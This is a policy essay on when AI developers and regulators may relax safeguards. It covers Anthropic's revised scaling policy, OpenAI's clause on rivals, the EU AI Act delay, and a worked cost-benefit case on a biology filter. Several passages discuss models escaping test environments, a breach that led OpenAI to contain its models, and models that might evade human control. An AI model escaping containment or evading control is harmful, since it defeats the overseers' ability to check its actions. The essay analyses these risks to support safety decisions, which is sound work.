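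GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

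Anthropic's main argument was that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore relaxed a safeguard partly because of a forecast about its rivals, and it gave no probability for that forecast.

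Anthropic had other reasons too. Governments had shown little interest in safety rules, and unclear test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the planned safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

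Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one:

- If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

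Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. If Sacks is right that leading models tend to stay close together, this may be the most common situation. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasons for continuing, and if those reasons depended heavily on the risks from other companies' models, its board and an independent trust would have to approve them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This criticism has some force because Anthropic itself says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If its example encouraged others to make commitments, dropping one may encourage them to drop theirs. An Anthropic executive replied that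 unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The company kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and promised to maintain or improve them. A revision in April 2026 gave the trust the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. OpenAI's decision to slow down in August shows that a company can do so without waiting for its competitors. But an optional pause is less reliable than a promised one, because the company will face the choice when pausing is most expensive.

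### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI published a framework that allows it to lower its safeguards for a type of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

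Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Being more careful than the least careful company is a low standard, and it falls further if that company becomes more careless. OpenAI's conditions answer part of this objection, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. It does not appear to have used the clause, and its changes in August 2026 made its safeguards stricter.

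A rival's lack of safeguards is a better reason to relax some safeguards than others. Suppose an attacker wants help making a weapon and two companies have equally capable models. If only one model refuses, the attacker will use the other, so the refusals prevent little harm.

That reasoning does not apply to a model that escapes from a company's own test environment. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of an escape that causes serious harm. The chance of at least one such escape in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one company cuts its own risk to 0.1%, it removes almost all of its share of the danger, and the total falls to 4.0% even if the other four do nothing. The Hugging Face breach was a failure of this kind, and a rival's poor safeguards would not have justified OpenAI containing its models less carefully.

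### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test "high-risk" AI systems for accuracy, manage their risks and allow for human oversight. These systems include those used to analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. The requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties, and Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

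Legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and starting on time would have greatly increased companies' costs. They did not justify it by predicting that the risks would be small. The delay left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones.

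These are reasonable grounds for some delay, because a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But they concern the cost of the safeguard, and a decision to postpone it also depends on the harm people will suffer in the meantime. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing, even though keeping the original dates was such an option.

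A rough calculation shows why the comparison would have been useful. The EU has about 450 million residents. If the delay left one in every thousand of them €1,000 worse off through harm the duties would have prevented, such as a wrongly refused loan or job application, the loss would be about €450 million. That is more than the highest estimate of the savings. Nobody knows whether the real loss is larger or smaller than this.

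The delay may also have lasting effects. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies now have 12 or 16 more months to bring such systems to market.

The Commission originally wanted the duties to start after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case that never happened. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, legislators will have the same reason for another postponement.

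### Forecasts in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has also tried to use forecasts to prepare safeguards in advance. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers of the most capable models divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any of their existing ones. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample framework based largely on the Code, with a section for these estimates.

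The estimates could help with the problem OpenAI had in August 2026. If a developer expects to reach a higher tier in 9 to 18 months and its security upgrade takes a year, it should start the upgrade now, because the model could arrive three months before the upgrade is finished. A developer that looked only at the middle of the range, about 13 months, might think it had a month to spare.

But the same estimate could also justify delay, since a developer that expects to reach the next tier in 2030 has an apparent reason not to build safeguards for it yet. Developers also have a financial interest in predicting late dates. Regulators can limit this bias by recording each estimate and comparing it with what happens, which would gradually produce the track record that AI forecasting lacks.

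### Safeguards that were too broad

Some relaxations, such as the EU's change to the definition of "safety component", correct a rule that covers too much. AI that serves as a safety component in certain products counts as high-risk, and legislators thought the old definition was unclear enough to include systems that posed little danger. The new law excludes from the definition AI whose only purpose is a benefit such as convenience, user assistance or better performance, provided that its failure would not endanger people or property.

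This relaxation is well designed because it keeps the duties wherever a failure would be dangerous. Legislators relied on the law's purpose and on complaints about its wording rather than on a study of accidents. That seems sufficient here, though companies will be the first to judge whether a failure could be dangerous.

Anthropic's change in May 2025 had a weaker justification. Its ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the company widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the dangers from automated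 AI research did not generally depend on theft.

The argument is plausible, but a single insider who published stolen weights would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model. Anthropic gave no estimate of how likely that was. It narrowed the standard, making it easier to meet, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it concluded that persuasion did not fit its framework, which covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not argue that its models were unpersuasive, and it kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such a framework should track risks long before they become problems. Moving persuasion to another part of the company's safety work could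 be sensible, but only if somebody there still tests for it.

The best evidence for relaxing a safeguard came from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research systems on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This broad precaution must have stopped a lot of harmless work. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused tasks one at a time. They allowed some to resume under the new controls and required further changes to others. Tasks involving Astra had to meet the strictest standard, and safety research was among the first work to move to the new systems.

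OpenAI could relax this safeguard without predicting when models would become dangerous, because its staff could inspect each task and the system it ran on, and could quickly stop a task again. If the new monitoring flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The main weakness was that OpenAI reviewed its own systems while every paused task was delaying its research.

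## Deciding whether to relax an AI safeguard: a procedure and a worked case

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff could inspect each paused task before letting it resume. Most decisions to relax an AI safeguard can't be checked this directly, because they depend on what strangers would do with a model or what a future model will be able to do. A company or regulator can still work through the questions in a fixed order, which makes it harder to choose the standard of proof after seeing the evidence.

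### The procedure

1. Name the safeguard and the harm it prevents. "Biology safeguards" could mean a filter that blocks dangerous answers, security for the model's weights, or checks on who can open an account. If the name is too vague, evidence against one of these can end up justifying the removal of another.

2. Set the stand-down threshold before looking at the forecast, using the cost of the safeguard and the loss it would prevent. If the threshold moves once the results are in, this step has failed.

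3. Write down the forecast's conditions and check which of them hold. For an AI model they include who used it, with what tools and for how long. Polio planners had a list of conditions in 2016 and went ahead with most of them unmet.

4. Look up the forecaster's record on similar questions. The common mistake is to borrow a record from an easier question, for example by trusting someone's forecast of epidemics because they predicted test scores well.

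5. Require the case for relaxing to hold at the upper bound of the risk, not only at the central estimate. The bound does not replace the actual probability in the cost-loss rule, but it shows how far the decision depends on thin evidence. If it reverses the answer, the evidence may support a short, reversible experiment but not a permanent change. A team that reports "no significant difference" as "no difference" has skipped this step.

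6. Prefer evidence close to the harm. Watching people do laboratory work tells a reviewer more about the risk of an epidemic than a written test does. Something has gone wrong if a pile of test scores outweighs the one good trial, in either direction.

7. Obtain a review from someone who gains nothing from the relaxation, can see the underlying data and can refuse. A reviewer who saw only a summary, or who could not delay the decision, has not provided one.

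8. Compare warning time with restoration time. An engineer who quotes only the time needed to switch a filter back on has left out the time needed to notice the danger and decide.

9. Relax in stages, with a trigger for reversing each stage and a date on which the relaxation lapses unless somebody renews it. Without the date, a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone choosing that. A trigger that nobody measures is no better than none.

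Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing AI policy, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, but they doubt that the response should be automatic. AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, yet policy hardly changed, partly because people disagreed about what each milestone meant. Their caution is fair when applied to broad triggers for national policy, but a trigger for reversing a single relaxation is easier to act on, because everyone already knows that the response is to restore the safeguard.

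### A biology filter and the 2025 laboratory trial

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer wants to relax the filter that stops its newest model from giving detailed help with making viruses. The developer cites the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which beginners with language models did no better than beginners with only the internet. The harm in question is an epidemic started by someone who could not have made the virus without the model. Assume the filter costs $50 million a year, including the value of the help that legitimate biologists lose.

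To set the threshold, the developer needs to know how much the model would have to help beginners before the filter was worth its cost. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a fivefold improvement in beginners' success, and the answers imply that a full set of safeguards across the industry is worth about $3.6 billion a year. Suppose one company's filter supplies a tenth of that value, or $360 million a year, and that the risk rises in proportion to the improvement. A doubling is a quarter of the way from no improvement to a fivefold one, so it would make the filter worth $90 million a year. The filter then breaks even if the model multiplies beginners' success by about 1.6.

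The result depends heavily on the assumed tenth. If rivals offered equally capable models with no filter, this company's filter might supply only a hundredth of the benefit and would be worth keeping only if the model made success more than six times as likely.

### Whether the trial excludes a doubling

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 others (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

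(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂],

which here is −1.4 ± 7.5, or −8.8 to +6.1 points. That formula is unreliable when there are so few successes. Newcombe's method, which builds the interval from a separate one for each group, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

Doubling a 6.6% success rate would add 6.6 points. The textbook interval narrowly excludes an increase that large, but the more reliable one narrowly includes it. Both comparisons treat 6.6% as the true rate without models, although only five people in that group succeeded. An interval for the ratio of the two rates avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues put the ratio at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial excludes a fivefold improvement but not a doubling.

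How much this matters depends on the threshold. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Their example is a fivefold improvement. At the success rates in this trial, detecting a fivefold improvement would take about 55 people in each group, while detecting a doubling would take about 530. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder.

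Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers with a null result to run an equivalence test, to check whether the data rule out effects above a limit set in advance. If the limit is a doubling, a standard one-sided test on these figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual 5% level.

Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, which suggests that models made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it makes better use of the data.

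| Effect on beginners' success | Source | Yearly value of the filter | At a cost of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 times | Trial result | None | Drop |
| 1.32 times | Combined estimate | $29 million | Drop |
| 2 times | Not excluded | $90 million | Keep |
| 2.62 times | Upper end of the trial's interval | $146 million | Keep |
| 5 times | Excluded | $360 million | Keep |

The developer in this case wants to relax the filter on a model much newer than those of mid-2025. If it served only mid-2025 models and beginners were the only concern, the central estimates would favour dropping the filter and the upper bound would favour keeping it. Relaxing it for a few months, with close monitoring, would then be defensible, because a filter on a company's own servers is easy to restore.

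### Newer models, skilled users and an old result

Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. In the 15 months after the study ended, METR's time horizon probably grew between 10-fold and 18-fold, based on doubling times of 4.4 and 3.6 months. The models have therefore changed a great deal, but growth on software tasks does not show how much more they help in a laboratory.

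More direct evidence on newer models is mixed. The forecasters who expected 7% of the language-model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat were predicting almost no benefit, since 7% is only about 1.1 times the internet group's rate in the first trial. But Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. In most of those tests, participants picked tasks from a shared list that also determined whether they could use a model, which is weaker than random assignment. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave novices the key scientific paper, which probably made the models look less useful.

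*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA made to order. Wrong advice was one of the main obstacles in the 2025 trial, so if newer models no longer give it, the trial's result no longer describes them. Accurate guidance does not show, however, that a beginner could follow it.

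Amazon's evidence is more favourable to the developer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Using criteria set in advance, the researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons. But writing a plan is further from the harm than laboratory work is, and the biology finding is another null result. The radiological finding also shows why the developer should name the harm precisely, since a filter relaxed for biology could still be needed for radiological questions.

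The trial also included only beginners, so it provides no evidence about trained biologists. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can also "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test far more designs than before. A smaller relative improvement can matter more for experts because they start from a higher success rate. If a trained biologist has a 30% chance of completing a procedure, a model that makes success 1.5 times as likely adds 15 percentage points, more than twice what a doubling adds for the beginners in the trial. It is unclear which group adds more risk, because there are far fewer trained biologists than beginners and few people in either group want to start an epidemic.

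The result is also old. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so on that schedule the next trial would have been due four days after the paper's date.

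The developer should keep the filter on its newest model because the trial tested other models, left out skilled users and could not exclude an effect large enough to make the filter worthwhile.

### Findings that would change the answer

A repeat of the trial with current models could justify relaxing the filter if the upper end of its interval was below 1.6. Making the tasks easier would be cheaper than recruiting a thousand people. If 30% of participants could finish without a model, about 65 in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. The developer would also need a similar result for trained biologists. The METR post says that trials with experts will be substantially harder to design and suggests piloting them now.

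The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as the filter is assumed to cost every two weeks. A developer that finds its filter expensive therefore has a good reason to help pay for a better trial. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using a formula fitted to earlier trials to estimate a new model's effect from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when an estimate is worrying. There are still too few laboratory trials to fit such a formula reliably.

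If a repeat of the study found a large effect, that would settle the decision in favor of keeping the filter. The METR post gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clarify the danger. A gain of that size would more than triple beginners' success rate, from 6.6% to 21.6%, and make the filter worth about $200 million a year.

In the meantime, the developer could exempt biologists at institutions with their own biosafety committees from the filter for routine work. If this halved the filter's cost to $25 million, the filter would break even at 1.3 times instead of 1.6, which would strengthen the case for keeping the rest of it. The exemption should end after six months, or sooner if anyone misuses an approved account.

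Restoring a filter may take only days, but a user who has already received the instructions keeps them. There may also be no sign of danger until people fall ill. The triggers for restoring the filter therefore have to rely on earlier evidence, such as a new trial or a pattern of suspicious requests.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Organising the first trial took four people more than a year, and new models will be released before the next one is finished. Researchers and company leaders disagree about what to do in the meantime.

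Sarma and colleagues advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. In the biology case, that means treating the new model as if it could help and keeping the filter. But they also write that aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. An expensive filter is more like such a requirement than like a testing facility, so its owner still has to compare costs.

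In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit their effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, centred on society's resilience. For biology, that could mean screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early. If they are right about availability, one company's filter prevents less harm than it seems to, and the break-even point rises.

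They support their view of AI research with a test in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. This result is less reassuring about biology, because copying a known virus does not require original research. Resilience also takes years to build, so it cannot replace the filter this winter.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has said it will adopt a 14-day version, according to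 The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

An eight-week laboratory trial would fit inside a 60-to-90-day waiting period if a team had prepared it in advance, but not inside a 14-day one. The waiting period restricts AI research but not public use, so the public could still use the model before the trial ended. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day one by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from an uncertain model. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but prefers an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China.

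Alek Westover, writing for the same project, doubts that more careful review would help. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a system in which a company must present a safety case, a structured argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must stop if outside auditors find it unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors would probably approve dangerous models anyway because of strong pressure to continue. Westover compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. The post's alternatives include banning companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

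This objection is strongest for models that might evade human control, because evaluators do not know what a convincing test would look like. A trial can answer the narrower question of whether a model helps beginners grow a virus. A fixed six-month rule removes the need to judge each model, but somebody must still decide when to relax the rule, and that decision needs the evidence that Westover thinks is missing.

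### Whether the burden of proof locks in bad rules

The procedure requires more evidence to relax a safeguard than developers needed in 2025 to add their biology safeguards as a precaution. If removing such a safeguard takes years of trials, one added by mistake could outlast the models it was written for. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, raises the same concern about legislation.

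Relaxing a safeguard can reasonably require more evidence than keeping it for another year, because relaxing it can be harder to undo. The amount of extra evidence should depend on how hard the change is to reverse, so publishing a model's weights should require much more and adjusting a filter only a little more. The standard must also be achievable, and no trial could prove that a harmful effect is exactly zero. A company that adopted a filter because it could not exclude a harmful effect should therefore be able to drop it after excluding an effect of the size that mattered, here 1.6 times.

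Scheduled reviews limit the cost of mistakenly keeping a safeguard. Suppose a useless safeguard costs $50 million a year, and without a review there is a 10% chance each year that somebody gets it removed. On average, it will last ten years and waste $500 million. A yearly review that identifies useless safeguards half the time cuts these averages to two years and $100 million, not counting the cost of the reviews or the harm from removing useful safeguards by mistake.

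A sunset clause goes further by ending a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. People who want to keep the rule then have to make the case for it, which suits measures that officials could quickly bring back. Sunset clauses are riskier for protections against rare catastrophes, because several quiet years may persuade people that the protection is unnecessary, and a busy legislature can let it expire without discussion. A compulsory review is better for those safeguards, with the rule staying in force until somebody decides to change it.

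### Developers as judges of their own forecasts

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public. A developer deciding whether to relax a filter has the same conflict of interest, because it saves money and wins customers by concluding that its model is harmless.

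A developer's conflict of interest makes its statement weaker evidence, though not worthless. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and its developer calls 95% of safe models safe but also 60% of dangerous ones. After hearing "safe" from this developer, a regulator should still put the chance of danger at about 14%. If an outside auditor calls 90% of safe models safe and only 10% of dangerous ones, hearing "safe" from the auditor should lower the estimate to about 3%. With a threshold of 5%, only the auditor's statement would justify relaxing the safeguard.

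Some company-funded research deserves more trust than this example suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the 2025 laboratory trial, but its funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Amazon's researchers reported that their own company's model gave material help with radiological attack plans. But outsiders cannot know how many unfavourable studies companies leave unpublished.

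Without such rules, a funder's money and access can damage confidence even in good work. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues say the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

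Amodei's proposals partly address Karpf's objection. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, evaluators would work inside companies with roughly an employee's access, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputes over the power to block models but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

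Outside auditors can fail too. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to approve relaxing the safeguard, and one who sees only selected documents cannot check what was left out. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor, paying the auditor from a fee on all developers, and requiring the company to answer requests for data. The auditor should also publish a forecast as a probability before the outcome is known, so that later auditors and regulators can check its accuracy. The company's engineers know the model best and should supply much of the evidence, but they should not set the threshold or decide whether the evidence meets it.

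### Postponing a safeguard that does not exist yet

The procedure needs several changes when a developer is deciding whether to postpone a new security system. A developer that removes a working filter can put it back, but one that postpones a system it hasn't built may not know how long the system will take to build or whether it will work.

When deciding whether to postpone building a safeguard, the developer should use construction time instead of restoration time, and should estimate it as a range. Suppose a security system should take 12 months to build but has a one-in-four chance of taking 18. Forecasters put the chance of a dangerous capability at 10% within 12 months, 30% within 18 and 45% within 24. If work starts now, the chance that the capability arrives before the system is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15%. If work starts in six months, it is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 45%, or 34%.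 If the capability arriving first would cost $500 million on average, the delay adds about $94 million in expected losses, so postponing is worthwhile only if it saves more than that.

The developer can often postpone using a safeguard while still building it. The METR post separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably, and notes that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Running an early version on a small share of requests shows how often it blocks harmless ones and how much it costs. It also gives the developer a tested safeguard to fall back on instead of only a written plan.

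The developer should name a cruder protection that it can use immediately, until the safeguard is ready, such as limiting the model to a few supervised users or delaying its release. If nobody is willing to use that protection, the developer has no fallback, and the case for starting to build the safeguard now is much stronger.

An unbuilt safeguard has no record of preventing harm, so its estimated benefit is less certain than an existing safeguard's. That uncertainty is a reason to start with a pilot and abandon the design if it fails, rather than to wait, because waiting produces no evidence about whether the safeguard works.

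The postponement needs an expiry date. On that date, the postponed work should begin unless a named official renews the delay and publishes new evidence for it. The official should also publish the earlier forecasts, so readers can see whether the dangerous capability still looks as far away as it did at the last renewal.
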